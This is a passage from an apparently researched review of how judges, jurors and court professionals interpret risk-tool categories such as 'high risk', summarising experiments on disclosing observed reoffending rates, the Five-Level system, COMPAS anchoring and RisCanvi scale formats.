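| 2 | 5–6 | 21–40% | 10.5% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 7–8 | 41–60% | 19.9% | 10.6% |
| 4 | 9–10 | 61–80% | 29.1% | 15.6% |
| 5 | 11 or more | 81–100% | 36.1% | 19.8% |

A judge who read category 5 as a risk of at least 81% would overestimate the rate by at least 45 points on the broad measure and 61 on the narrow one. On the narrow measure, the rates for all five categories fall within the range that this reading assigns to category 1. Readers can easily lose track of which outcomes a figure counts. Partnership on AI, for example, describes its 35% figure for the top category as the share of people who missed court or were rearrested, but the rate in the federal data comes close to that only if revocations are also counted.

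The federal rates cover only people whom judges released, about half of those assessed. If judges detained the riskiest people in each category, the rates for everyone assessed would be higher. The top category's broad rate would still have to more than double to reach 81%.

The same score can correspond to different rates in different places, so a judge who learned the right figure for one jurisdiction could be wrong in another. In the developer's data for the Public Safety Assessment, 55% of people with the top score for new arrests were rearrested before trial, according to The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray*. In Cook County, Illinois, 24% of released people with that score were charged with a new offence. For the top violence rating, the figures were 7% in the developer's data and under 1% in Cook County. Part of the gap may come from the Cook County figures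 counting charges rather than arrests.

### Where professionals think "high" begins

In structured professional judgement, a clinician works through a set list of risk factors and then decides, without fixed cut points, whether someone's risk is low, medium or high. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* points out that this method also leaves the clinician to decide what those words mean. The clinician who writes "high" and the judge who reads it may then have different probabilities in mind without knowing it.

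In *Does Using Nonnumerical Terms to Describe Risk Aid Violence Risk Communication?* (2008), Hilton, Carter and colleagues found that even the sixty forensic clinicians they studied disagreed about what verbal risk terms mean.

Gale, Hawley and Sivakumaran (2011), in *Classification of Risk in Psychiatry*, measured how much 252 British mental health professionals disagreed when labelling probabilities high, medium or low. The participants read about a computer program that could predict an event very accurately, and labelled each of its results for 12 fictitious patients, which ranged from 0.0003% to 20%. The event was the patient killing someone for a quarter of the professionals, and serious self-harm, losing a job, or passing nausea from medication for the other three groups.

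For a fatal assault, one professional used "high" only for the 20% risk, while another started using it at 0.005% (1 in 20,000), a 4,000-fold difference. The typical professional started using "high" at about 0.9%. For risks in the middle of the list, professionals sometimes split almost evenly among the three labels.

These results cover only the 130 people who used the words in a consistent order. The other 122 gave at least one smaller probability a higher label than a larger one. Psychiatrists were the most consistent group, at 78%, compared with 35% of occupational therapists.

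The list probably influenced the answers. Many people may have called 20% high simply because it was the largest number on the list, and a list that ran to 90% might have produced very different cut points. Gale and colleagues also asked people to label a probability they already had, whereas a judge sees the label and has to infer the probability. Their results are good evidence that professionals have no common cut point for "high", but they do not show what percentage a judge infers from the word.

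*The case against categorical risk estimates* also concludes that there is no consensus in the wider literature on what level of risk "high" denotes. It reports that judges and practitioners nevertheless prefer categories to numbers.

### Two tools, two labels

A parole officer who has learned exactly what "well above average" means on one tool might not be able to apply that knowledge to another tool that uses the same words. *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication* (Hogan and Olver, 2021) compared the labels that two tools, the Static-99R and the VRS-SO, gave to 1,404 men in prison treatment programmes for sexual offending in Canada and New Zealand. Both tools predict new sexual offences and sort people into the same five levels, under a shared scheme meant to make labels consistent. The Static-99R uses ten facts about the man and his past offences.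 The study used the 17 VRS-SO items that treatment might change, such as attitudes and habits.

The Static-99R and the VRS-SO items gave the same label in 35.2% of cases. About 26% would have matched by chance, given how often each tool assigned each label, so the shared scheme produced only modest agreement. In 18.4% of cases, the labels were at least two levels apart, which is too large a gap to result from borderline scores. Of the 362 men the Static-99R placed in the top level, the VRS-SO items placed 100 in the same level and 126 at least two levels lower.

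Both tools can be sound and still give different labels, because they measure different things. A man with a long record may have few of the current problems that treatment targets. The two halves of the VRS-SO, one covering past facts and the other changeable ones, matched in only 38.3% of cases. A judge who sees one label can't know that another reasonable tool would have produced a different one.

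Hogan and Olver chose these specialised tools partly because their designs differ so much. Two ordinary pretrial checklists that both rely on criminal records might agree more often.

### Why readers get the labels wrong

Eckhouse and colleagues base their comparison on the idea that people assume risk categories are equally wide. In practice, the widths often differ. Partnership on AI gives the example of Colorado's pretrial tool, where the lowest category covers scores of 0 to 17 and the highest covers 51 to 82.

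None of these studies tested the equal-width explanation directly, but McPhee and colleagues' survey allows a rough check. Four equal bands would have midpoints of 12.5%, 37.5%, 62.5% and 87.5%. The average estimates for a generic youth were 18%, 37%, 61% and 73%. The middle two fit very well and the outer two are closer to 50%, which would happen if some participants used equal bands and others guessed more cautiously. The average estimates for Michael fit much worse at the top. Not everyone used equal bands, because the "low" band would end at 25% and at least one participant answered 50%.

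Another proposed cause is that readers mistake a rank for a probability. Greene and colleagues argue that labels based on rank mislead when an outcome is rare. In their example, the rate of missed court is 4.9%, so even people whose risk is well above average may be very likely to attend. They did not test how judges read the labels.

Hilton and colleagues provide the closest experimental evidence. Clinicians in their study changed their verbal risk ratings of one group of violent offenders when they compared it with another group, so clinicians choose risk words partly by comparison. An experimenter could test whether readers mistake such a word for a fixed probability by giving two groups of judges the same label, telling only one group that it reflects a rank, and comparing their probability estimates.

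People may also overestimate how common serious outcomes are. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) shows how low the probability of violence can be for someone flagged as "high violence risk". Suppose that 3% of defendants would commit a violent offence, and that the tool flags those people four times as often as it flags everyone else. Before the flag, the odds of violence are 3 to 97. The flag multiplies them by four, to 12 to 97, so 12 in 109 flagged people, or 11%, would commit a violent offence.

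Staff in McPhee and colleagues' survey put the chance of violent reoffending at 43% for a "high" risk youth and 57% for a "very high" risk one. The 11% figure is not the right benchmark for these estimates, because it concerns a different population. At every risk level, the staff's estimate for violent reoffending was between 62% and 77% of their estimate for reoffending of any kind, yet violence accounts for less than a third of youth arrests in the United States. The two ratios are not strictly comparable, because a youth with several new arrests has several chances of a violent one, but the gap suggests that staff overestimated violence in particular.

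A broad definition of the outcome may add to the problem. NAPSA, the American association of pretrial services agencies, argues that the term "failure to appear" leads courts to overestimate risk, because many people who miss a hearing were not trying to flee. It did not test how judges interpret the term.

Gale and colleagues tested whether the severity of an outcome changes the label people give to its probability. Professionals started to use "high" at a lower probability for a fatal assault than for the other three outcomes. But they used much the same cut points for serious self-harm as for nausea, so only death seems to have changed the label. This could mislead a reader even if nobody misjudges how common killings are. A clinician might write "high" because a 1% chance of a killing is alarming, and a judge might read the word as "more likely than not".

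### From a wrong reading to a different decision

As in the invented court, correcting a judge's misreading changes her decision only if it moves her estimate across her threshold.

McPhee and colleagues' results suggest that correcting people's risk estimates could have only a small effect on their decisions, even where those estimates matter. If the link between estimates and placement were causal, a participant who put Michael's risk at 53% and then learned that the true rate was 30% would lower the likelihood of placement by only about four points. However, a boy who fails a marijuana test is an easy case for leniency, and the estimate might matter more with a more serious charge.

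Hilton and colleagues found that adding verbal terms to numerical probabilities had no effect on clinicians' hypothetical decisions, which suggests that labels contribute little once people know the probability. Disclosing the mapping instead adds a number for people who have only the label. However, Hogan and Olver warn that people interpret reoffending rates in idiosyncratic ways too, and Greene and colleagues accept that categories can make judges more consistent if they would interpret raw probabilities differently from one another.

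The estimates also err by being both too high and too low. Among staff who read that Michael was "high" risk, one person estimated 81% and another 0%. Disclosing an observed rate of 40% would lower the first estimate and raise the second. Disclosure could therefore change many individual decisions while leaving the overall detention rate almost unchanged, so an experiment that compared only average decisions might miss the effect.

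## Experiments that change what users are told about a category

No published experiment on a criminal justice tool appears to have tested mapping disclosure directly, though such a test would be easy to design. Every judge would read the same case with the same score and label, such as "8, high risk", and a random half would also see the cut points, the observed rates or both. Any difference between the halves beyond chance would be due to the added information.

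None of the closest experiments tests cut points alone, because they all change something else at the same time. Some replace the label with an observed rate. One adds both a rate and a treatment plan to the label, and another adds standard definitions that include recommendations for supervising the person. In Pennsylvania, researchers asked court professionals for an estimate, showed them the tool's output and asked again.

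### A rate in place of the label

Varela, Boccaccini and colleagues (2014) tested three ways of explaining a risk score with 211 adults who had reported for jury duty. Each participant read a short tutorial on the Static-99R, a tool that predicts new sexual offences, and then a description of an offender and his crimes. The researchers varied the offender's score, which was 1 or 6, and the sentence that explained it. Palo Alto University's *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk* summarises the experiment.

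| Format | Score of 1 | Score of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Low risk | High risk |
| Relative risk | Three-quarters of the typical sex offender's rate | 2.91 times the typical sex offender's rate |
| Observed rate | 9.4% had a new arrest for a sexual offence within five years | 31.2% had a new arrest for a sexual offence within five years |

All participants saw the score. The category group also saw a label, while the observed-rate group saw a rate instead of a label.

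Participants who read a category rated the man with a score of 6 as clearly riskier than the man with a score of 1. Those who read a relative risk saw only a small difference between the two men, and those who read an observed rate saw almost no difference, even though one rate was more than three times the other.

The format also changed how people rated the same man. When his score was 6, the category group rated him higher than the other two groups did. *'He seems odd'* (2021), a later experiment with mock jurors, reports the gap between the category and observed-rate groups as 0.68 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a normal curve, about three-quarters of the people who read "high" rated him above the average for people who read "31.2%". When his score was 1, the category group gave the lowest ratings, but the difference was not significant.

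The ratings were not percentages, so it is hard to tell whether the rate made anyone more accurate. When asked whether Mr Donaldson would commit a new sexual offence within five years, 95% of participants said he would. Even if all of the roughly 11 people who disagreed had been among the 35 or so who read "9.4%", about two-thirds of that group would still have predicted a new offence.

Both rates may have sounded low to participants. Varela and colleagues cite research in which 75% to 80% of laypeople believed that sexual offenders will reoffend, while pooled studies put the rate of sexual reoffending at about 11.5%. Someone who expects most offenders to reoffend may find 9.4% and 31.2% equally hard to believe. Varela and colleagues also suggest that the gap between the rates was too small to seem meaningful, or that participants struggled with numbers. The relative-risk group's answers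 give some support to the last explanation, because almost 80% of those who read that Mr Donaldson's rate was three-quarters of the typical offender's said he was more likely than other offenders to reoffend.

The researchers took these rates from the Static-99R norm group with the highest reoffending. In the routine norm group, which the tool's workbook recommends for most evaluations, the five-year rates are 3.8% for a score of 1 and 14.7% for a score of 6. An expert could therefore truthfully report either 14.7% or 31.2% for the same score of 6. Only 4% of offenders score above 6, so with the routine norms most of the rates jurors hear would be 14.7% or lower, and the differences between them would be even easier to miss.

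Krauss, Cook and Klapatch (2018), in *Risk assessment communication difficulties*, extended the comparison to mock jurors' verdicts. Twenty American states and the federal government can confine people who have finished a sentence for a sexual offence if, among other conditions, they are likely to commit another. Juries usually decide these cases. Krauss and colleagues simulated such a hearing and varied the expert's testimony across four risk levels based on the Static-99R. Some jurors heard the risk described with a verbal label and others with a number.

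Jurors voted for confinement more often as the risk level rose when it was given as a label, but the level made no reliable difference to the verdict when it was given as a number. Jurors overestimated reoffending, especially when they heard a label for one of the higher levels. They also treated the four levels as if there were only two, "low" and "high".

In both experiments, labels made people respond to the difference between a risky person and a less risky one, but they also raised estimates that were already too high. With numbers alone, verdicts did not depend on the person's risk, which is hard to defend under a law about likely reoffending. These results therefore count against replacing labels with bare rates. They do not show how jurors would respond to seeing "high" and "31.2%" together, as they would in a court that disclosed the rate behind each label.

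*‘He seems odd’* found a stronger response to a tool's results. Its 427 American participants read about a man's background, estimated his risk of sexual reoffending, read Static-99R information that put him at moderate risk, and estimated again. Half read a flattering background, in which he managed a bank and played the organ at church. The rest read that he was a janitor whose neighbour thought him odd. These details do not predict sexual reoffending, but participants who read the unflattering version gave higher first estimates. After participants read the tool's results, the difference between the two groups' estimates was no longer significant.

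The second estimates were also badly skewed. The researchers had planned to exclude any estimate extremely far from the median. This rule excluded none of the first estimates but 100 of the second, all of them far above the median. Most people seem to have settled close to one another, while nearly a quarter remained well above them. All participants saw the same Static-99R information, so the experiment cannot show which part of it changed their estimates.

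### A rate beside the label

Batastini, Vitacco and colleagues (2019) came closer to testing the effect of adding a rate to a label. They studied 155 people who had served on a criminal jury. According to Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability*, the participants learned about a defendant and then listened to recorded expert testimony while following a transcript. The expert had used the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a tool that predicts new violence. Each participant heard one of six randomly assigned versions of the results.

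| Version | "Medium risk" label | Rate of new violence | Plan for managing the risk | Bar chart and medical example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management | No | No | Yes | No |
| Category | Yes | No | No | No |
| Number | No | Yes | No | No |
| Number, with explanation | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Combined | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Combined, with explanation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Jurors who heard only the label or only the management plan gave the highest estimates of new violence, far above the expert's rate. This was true for seven-year and ten-year estimates, and when jurors chose a risk category themselves. The bar chart and the medical example, meant to make the number easier to grasp, had no effect.

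The closest test of disclosing observed rates is the comparison between the category version and the combined version. Both groups heard "medium risk", but the combined group also heard the rate and the plan, and it gave lower estimates. The plan is unlikely to explain the difference, because jurors who heard only the plan gave high estimates. The rate is a better explanation, but confirming it would require an experiment that added only the rate.

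Jurors who gave lower estimates may have remembered the expert's figure without changing their general view of how dangerous the defendant was. A juror who has just heard a seven-year rate can repeat it without much thought when asked to estimate the seven-year risk. When the researchers asked about a period that the expert had not mentioned, the format no longer mattered and jurors in every group overestimated the risk.

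This could also explain why these jurors followed the rate and Varela's participants did not. Batastini and colleagues asked for an estimate over the same period as the expert's figure, whereas Varela and colleagues asked for ratings, which participants could not copy from the figure they were given. The studies also involved different types of crime, and people hold particularly strong beliefs about sexual offenders.

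A bail judge who reads a two-year rearrest rate would have to make the same kind of conversion, which these jurors managed badly.

The format did not significantly affect the sentence jurors chose or how comfortable they were with release. The researchers suspect that the seriousness of the crime outweighed everything else. The groups were also small, with about 26 people in each, so a comparison of two groups could reliably detect only a gap of at least about 0.8 standard deviations. Comparing everyone who heard a rate with everyone who did not would lower that threshold to about 0.5. The experiment therefore rules out a very large effect on decisions but not a modest one.

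### Rates for every score, shown to court professionals

*Communicating Risk Information at Criminal Sentencing in Pennsylvania* (Ruback, Kempinen and colleagues, 2016) disclosed more to its participants than any of the other experiments. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission was developing a risk tool and wanted to know how to present it. The study surveyed 200 court practitioners in four counties: 24 judges, 73 probation officers, 57 prosecutors, 30 public defenders and 16 others. About a fifth of those invited by email took part.

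Each participant read one-page summaries of six real cases. After each one, they estimated the chance that the person would be arrested within three years, choosing from ten bands such as "20 to 30%". They then saw the person's score on a scale from 0 to 14 and the observed rearrest rate for every score, with the person's own highlighted. The tool had no categories at this stage. Participants then estimated the chance again and chose a sentence.

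| Case | Observed rate for the score | Average estimate before | Average estimate after | Chose prison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft 1 | 26% | 34.9% | 31.4% | 28% |
| Drug delivery 2 | 26% | 63.7% | 50.1% | 29% |
| Drug delivery 1 | 33% | 47.6% | 44.6% | 34% |
| Burglary 2 | 47% | 63.7% | 61.2% | 53% |
| Burglary 1 | 69% | 72.0% | 73.5% | 78% |
| Theft 2 | 69% | 75.8% | 76.7% | 76% |

In the four cases with lower scores, the average estimate fell only 15% to 39% of the way to the observed rate. In the second drug case, practitioners still put the person's chance of a new arrest at 50% just after reading that 26% of people with that score had one. In the two cases with the highest score, the average did not change significantly.

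Many people changed their estimates, some up and some down, which the averages don't show. In the first burglary case, 77 of 195 people changed theirs. The smallest possible change was ten points, so if all 77 had raised their estimates, the average would have risen by at least 3.9 points. It rose by 1.5, so some must have lowered them.

Ruback and colleagues offer several reasons why the tool's output did not influence participants more. Participants knew the cases were an exercise. They probably saw themselves as experts and may have treated individual cases as exceptions to the statistics. The summaries also contained the facts behind the score, such as age and prior record, so the score may have seemed to add nothing new. It is less likely that participants misunderstood the figures, because the estimates that moved significantly all moved in the right direction.

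Some of the remaining gap could be justified. The summaries included each person's education, work history and drug use, which the tool did not count, so the true risk of the person in the second drug case may not have been 26%. But it would be surprising if those facts doubled the risk.

The experiment had no group that saw the score without the rates, so it measures the combined effect of receiving both. A practitioner who saw only "4 out of 14" might have lowered the estimate just as much. People may also stay close to their first written answer, which would make the effect look smaller than it would be for someone who saw the rates from the start. The researchers varied whether the rates appeared in a table or a bar graph, and this made almost no difference.

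### What judges and clinicians do with a rate

Ruback and colleagues asked participants to choose a sentence only after showing them the tool's output, so they could not measure how the output changed it. *Communicating violence risk*, a University of Alabama dissertation, compared the decisions of a national sample of 403 American judges. Each judge read one case about involuntary civil commitment, in which a court decides whether to confine someone for mental health treatment. The cases varied in risk level, with two levels, and in the expert's message, with five kinds. Three kinds predicted violence, using a category, a probability or a frequency. The other two described the person's risk or explained how to manage it.

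Judges who read a prediction ruled more strictly than those who read a description or a management plan. The form of the prediction made no difference to their strictness, though they considered categories the most useful of the three. With about 80 judges for each message, the dissertation could have detected a difference of roughly 0.45 standard deviations between any two formats, a smaller effect than Batastini and colleagues could have detected. However, only 18% of the judges approached took part, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

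Adding a label to a probability did not change clinicians' decisions in the study by Hilton and colleagues, but the wording of the probability itself can affect decisions. Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues, in an article also titled *Communicating violence risk*, describe an earlier experiment in which clinicians were more likely to keep a patient in hospital when they read that "20 out of 100 patients" would be violent than when they read that violence was "20% likely". The proposed reason is that people can picture twenty patients more easily than a percentage. Ruback and colleagues cite a similar result, in which people favoured commitment more often when they read that someone was 26% likely to be violent than when they read that the person was 74% likely not to be.

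A court that discloses its observed rates still has to choose how to express them. It could print "54% of people in this category had a new arrest" or the equivalent "46% had no new arrest", but on this evidence the first could lead to more detention. The guidance for the Public Safety Assessment recommends expressing scores as a likelihood of success, which could favour release. The effect may be weaker for judges than for clinicians, since the judges in the Alabama dissertation ruled no more strictly after reading a frequency than after reading a probability.

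### Standard definitions for the categories

A court could give risk labels a fixed meaning across all tools, instead of adding a number to each tool's own labels. The Five-Level Risk and Needs System, from the Council of State Governments Justice Center in the United States, is meant to do this. Each level has a two-year reoffending rate, a description of the problems that people at that level usually have, and a recommended response. For example, people at Level III are expected to have several problems linked to offending, and the recommended response is 100 to 200 hours of treatment.

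Blais, Babchishin and Hanson (2021), in *Improving Our Risk Communication*, show how to fit an existing tool into the system. Their example is the BARR-2002R, a short tool with scores from −2 to 8 that predicts any new offence by men with a history of sexual offending. The procedure has five steps:

1. Estimate the two-year reoffending rate for each score from past cases.
2. Find the middle of the scale. Among 16,782 men under community supervision in Ontario, those with the median score on another tool had a rate of 21.6%. The nearest BARR-2002R score is 4, with a rate of 21.2%.
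3. Widen the middle by one point in each direction to allow for scoring errors. Level III therefore covers scores of 3 to 5.
4. Put every score with a rate below 5% in Level I. These are −2, −1 and 0.
5. Put the scores of 1 and 2 in Level II, and the scores above Level III in Level IV.

Blais and colleagues set the edges of Level III using the effect of an average treatment programme, which multiplies the odds of reoffending by about 0.70. In principle, a person who completes effective treatment could therefore move down a level.

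The system mixes absolute and relative scales. Level I means a risk below 5% wherever the tool is used, while Level III is defined relative to the typical person under supervision in Ontario. People in the same level can also still have different scores and different risks. The regression published by Blais and colleagues gives reoffending rates of about 14%, 21% and 31% for scores of 3, 4 and 5, so the riskiest people in Level III reoffend about twice as often as the least risky.

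The top of the scale could mislead readers too. Level V begins at a rate of 85%, but the highest published rate for the BARR-2002R is 54%, so it cannot place anyone there. Another tool placed nobody in Level V in two American samples totalling more than 61,000 people. A parole board member who reads "Level IV" and knows there are five levels could reasonably assume that the person falls short of the worst category, even when Level IV is the highest the tool can assign.

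In the preregistered study *Addressing racial bias in parole decisions*, Aelick, Blais and Babchishin (2026) tested the Five-Level system on 423 members of the public in Canada. Each participant read a mock parole case about an Indigenous or White client, with either the usual kind of risk report or a Five-Level report. The researchers hoped that standard definitions would reduce bias against Indigenous clients.

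The format had no effect on whether participants granted parole. Those with the Five-Level report gave more accurate information about the client's risk, but they found the report harder to understand and were less confident in their decisions. Participants were more likely to grant parole to the Indigenous client than to the White one, and they rated him more favourably. The researchers had expected the opposite bias, and without it the experiment was a poor test of whether definitions can reduce bias against Indigenous people.

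The result for parole is more credible because two of the three researchers had helped develop the Five-Level approach for other tools and had no obvious reason to want a null result. It is not very precise, though, because with about 210 people for each format and a parole rate near half, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 14 percentage points or more.

The lower confidence might mean that the definitions confused people, or that the usual report had made them surer than they should have been, in which case some doubt was an improvement. The lower ratings for understandability favour the first explanation, but the more accurate answers suggest that people learned from the report even if they found it difficult.

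Participants with the Five-Level report received a rate, a description of typical problems and a recommended response all at once, so even a clear effect on parole would not have shown which of the three caused it.

### Why perceived risk can change when decisions do not

The table sets the results side by side. "Perceived risk" includes both percentage estimates and ratings.

| Experiment | What the groups saw | Did perceived risk move? | Did the decision move? |
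|---|---|---|---|
| Varela and colleagues | Score with a category, a relative risk or an observed rate | Yes. For the high score, it was lower with a rate than with a category | Not measured |
| Krauss and colleagues | A category or a number, at four risk levels | Yes. Categories led to larger overestimates at higher levels | Yes. Verdicts followed the risk level only with categories |
| Batastini and colleagues | A category, a rate, a management plan or a combination | Yes. It was lower whenever jurors heard a rate | No, for both sentence and release |
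| Ruback and colleagues | Case facts first, then the score and the observed rate for every score | Yes, in four of six cases | Unknown, with no sentence chosen beforehand |
| *Communicating violence risk* (judges) | A category, a probability or a frequency | Not reported | No |
| Hilton and colleagues | A probability with or without a label | Not reported | No |
| Aelick and colleagues | The usual report or a Five-Level report | Yes. Answers about risk were more accurate | No |

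Batastini's jurors and Aelick's participants show the split between beliefs and decisions most clearly, because both experiments measured the two in the same people. One likely cause is a low decision threshold. For *How Likely Is "Likely To Reoffend" in Sex Offender Civil Commitment Trials?*, Knighton, Murrie and colleagues questioned 153 real jurors from 14 hearings on whether to confine sexual offenders after their sentences. They found that 81.7% of the jurors thought a 15% chance of reoffending was enough to call someone likely to reoffend. A juror with that threshold who hears "high" and imagines a 60% risk would reach the same verdict after learning that the true rate is 31%, because both figures are above 15%.

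For such a juror, an observed rate would matter most when it is below 15%, as it was for Mr Donaldson with a score of 1. But people in Varela's experiment gave the low-scoring man high ratings in every format, so the rate had the least influence in the cases where it could have changed a verdict. Knighton and colleagues questioned jurors after their verdicts, so some may have named a low threshold to justify their decision.

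Thresholds also vary with how much a person fears a particular mistake. In the Alabama dissertation, judges' fear of releasing someone who then becomes violent affected how strictly they ruled.

Decisions also depend on more than risk, especially in sentencing, where judges punish past conduct as well as try to prevent future crime. In Ruback's study, the first theft case and the second drug case had the same score and the same observed rate of 26%. After seeing that rate, practitioners estimated the risk at 31% for the theft and 50% for the drug offence, but almost the same share chose prison for each (28% and 29%).

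Across all six cases, the share who chose prison stayed within nine percentage points of the tool's observed rate and followed it more closely than the practitioners' own estimates did. This could be because prior arrests and the seriousness of the offence raise both the score and the sentence, which is a simpler explanation than that the rates guided the sentences even when people did not fully believe them. Testing between the two explanations would require a group that sentenced the same people without seeing the tool.

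Krauss's mock jurors are the exception in the table, because the format affected how their verdicts varied with risk. They may have heard the label as advice. Varela and colleagues warn that a clinician who uses a category can end up "implicitly recommending a course of action to the court". A juror who hears "high risk" as advice can vote for confinement without considering the probability, and printing the observed rate next to the label would then correct a belief that did not affect the verdict. This is a conjecture, because nobody has tested whether adding the rate weakens the label's effect on the verdict.

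Small samples may also partly explain the split. Small shifts show up in estimates on a percentage scale, while a yes-or-no decision changes only for people who were close to their threshold. Suppose disclosure lowers estimates by ten points, and this changes the share of people who choose custody by two percentage points, about the strength of the link McPhee and colleagues found among juvenile justice staff. If about half would choose custody without disclosure, an experiment would need roughly 9,800 people in each group to detect that change reliably, whereas Aelick and colleagues had about 210.

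## Experiments on how far people follow an algorithm's score

Explaining what a score means can improve a judge's estimate only if the judge moves it towards the score. Researchers call this movement reliance and usually measure it as Ruback and colleagues did, by comparing people's estimates before and after they see the tool's output. For example, someone who first estimates a risk at 60%, then sees the tool's estimate of 30% and changes their own to 50%, has moved 10 of the 30 points, a reliance of about a third.

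Participants in these experiments were told very different things about the risk scale. Some saw a COMPAS number and label without explanation. Others saw a prediction on a bar marked with risk levels, or a percentage with an explanation of how well such percentages matched actual rearrests. No experiment varied whether participants received that explanation, so differences between the studies' results could have other causes.

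### An unexplained COMPAS score

Vaccaro's Harvard undergraduate thesis, *Algorithms in Human Decision-Making* (2019), tested COMPAS scores in two experiments with American online crowdworkers. In one, 225 people read the same 40 short profiles of real defendants from Broward County, Florida. For each defendant, they gave their own risk score and predicted whether the person would commit another crime within two years.

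One group of 75 saw only the profiles. Another 75 also saw the defendant's COMPAS score and its level, with a sentence explaining that the software predicts new crimes within two years. They saw no cut points or observed rates.

People who saw the COMPAS score were right 51.0% of the time, compared with 54.2% for people who didn't. The difference was not significant (p = 0.146). The 95% confidence interval implied by that p-value runs from a loss of about 7.5 percentage points to a gain of about one, so a large improvement from showing the score is very unlikely. As Vaccaro notes, COMPAS alone was right 65.0% of the time, so participants would have been more accurate if they had followed it.

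They may not have known how, because the number and label did not show whether a new crime was more likely than not. This could explain part of the result, though Vaccaro did not test it.

The remaining 75 people saw the score with a disclaimer that some studies had questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk. The disclaimer was modelled on a warning recommended by Wisconsin's highest court. This group was right 53.5% of the time, which was not significantly different from the group that saw the score alone. The disclaimer gave people a reason to doubt the score but did not explain how to interpret it. Vaccaro also found that people who saw scores made predictions more favourable to white defendants than to black ones, and that the disclaimer did not significantly change this.

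The other experiment used false scores. One group saw each defendant's COMPAS score lowered by three points, with a minimum of 0, and the other saw it raised by three, with a maximum of 10. The average rating was 3.88 in the low-score group and 5.96 in the high-score group. Vaccaro describes the low-score group's ratings as 42.3% lower, which matches the difference divided by the midpoint of the two averages. Relative to the high-score group's average, they were 35% lower.

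An anchoring index expresses this pull as a share of the gap between the two numbers people saw. It would be 0% if they ignored the numbers and 100% if they copied them. The published index is about 57%, which looks high. The displayed scores were six points apart for defendants with true scores from 3 to 7, and three to five points apart for everyone else because the scale ran from 0 to 10. The ratings differed by 2.08 points, which is 35% of a six-point gap. An index of 57% would require an average gap of only about 3.7 points, so nearly all the defendants would need true scores at the very ends of the scale.

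It is also unclear how much of the score's influence came from the number rather than the label. A defendant with a true score of 5 was shown with a 2 in one group and an 8 in the other, which COMPAS labels low and high. If the printed label changed with the number, the label may have caused part of the effect, and if it did not, some participants saw a label that contradicted the number. The lowered scores could also include a 0, which is not on the COMPAS scale, but participants who had never seen the scale could not have noticed.

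### Is the pull a mistake?

Classic anchoring experiments use numbers that have nothing to do with the answer, so any influence they have is an error. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) had judges throw loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter in a hypothetical case. Judges who rolled a low number gave five months on average, and those who rolled a high number gave eight.

Risk scores contain information, so it was reasonable for Vaccaro's participants, who believed they were seeing real COMPAS scores, to adjust their ratings in response. They also had to answer on a scale that nobody had explained. Someone who has seen a long run of high scores may conclude that ratings of 6 or 7 are normal and use them more often, without thinking the defendants any more dangerous. Asking for a percentage as well would have shown whether participants had changed their beliefs or only how they used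 the scale.

The experiment is better evidence that people fail to correct a wrong score. The profiles included age, charge and criminal record, but participants did not use them to correct a three-point error. According to Vaccaro, participants only sometimes recognised that the score had influenced their decisions.

Professional experience may do little to reduce anchoring. In a 1987 experiment by Northcraft and Neale, estate agents and business students visited a house and valued it after reading a false asking price. The anchoring index was 41% for the agents and 48% for the students.

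### Absolute and relative scales in Catalonia

Prisons in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to predict, among other things, whether a prisoner will commit a violent offence after release. In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) built a more accurate version and tested how people responded to its predictions. To protect privacy, they created cases for the study by mixing the features of similar prisoners.

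Participants first practised on three cases and learned how each had turned out. They then all judged the same 11 cases. For each one, they read 23 facts about the person and placed a marker on a bar that showed five risk levels. Most then saw the tool's prediction on the same kind of bar and could revise their answer, while a control group never saw it.

The researchers measured accuracy mainly by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Three of the 11 people reoffended and eight did not, so there are 24 pairs to compare. A participant who ranks 16 of them correctly has an AUC of 0.67, and each additional correct pair adds about 0.04.

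The first round, with 247 crowdworkers, compared showing categories alone with showing categories and percentages. After participants saw the tool's prediction, their average AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.62 in the category group and from 0.58 to 0.61 in the group with percentages. Portela and colleagues list higher accuracy with categorical scales among their main findings, but the final difference was 0.014, equivalent to ranking about a third of one more pair of cases correctly.

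This round could not have shown much about the effect of showing percentages. People in the percentage group also saw which facts had contributed most to the prediction, so the groups differed in two ways. The tool's AUC on these cases was only 0.61, so even someone who copied its predictions exactly would hardly have improved.

For the second round, the researchers replaced two cases, which raised the tool's AUC to 0.75. All 146 crowdworkers used a bar with both categories and numbers. Some saw an absolute scale of probabilities from 0% to 100%, and others saw a relative scale of rank-based scores from 0 to 10. The researchers repeated the comparison with 148 crowdworkers in a third round and with two groups of specialists. The first group had 29 domain experts and 25 data scientists, and the second had 14 more professionals.

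| Participants who saw the tool's prediction | AUC on the absolute scale, before → after | AUC on the relative scale, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, second round (129) | 0.58 → 0.67 | 0.61 → 0.62 |
| Crowdworkers, third round (131) | 0.59 → 0.67 | 0.64 → 0.66 |
| Data science students (14) | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.59 → 0.67 |
| Data science professionals (11) | 0.74 → 0.73 | 0.67 → 0.72 |
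| Criminology students (4) | 0.77 → 0.83 | 0.75 → 0.73 |
| Justice professionals, first group (25) | 0.64 → 0.77 | 0.64 → 0.67 |
| Justice professionals, second group (14) | 0.55 → 0.70 | 0.56 → 0.59 |

Crowdworkers and justice professionals improved more with the absolute scale both times. Converting probabilities to ranks does not change the order of the cases, so someone who copied the tool's predictions would have had the same AUC on either scale. If the difference is real, it must come from how people used the predictions. They may have found a probability easier to combine with their own estimate.

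However, the evidence for a difference is weak. In the second round, the final gap between the scales was not significant. Data scientists improved more with the relative scale. The second group of professionals had only six people on the absolute scale, and the repeated pattern could be specific to these 11 cases.

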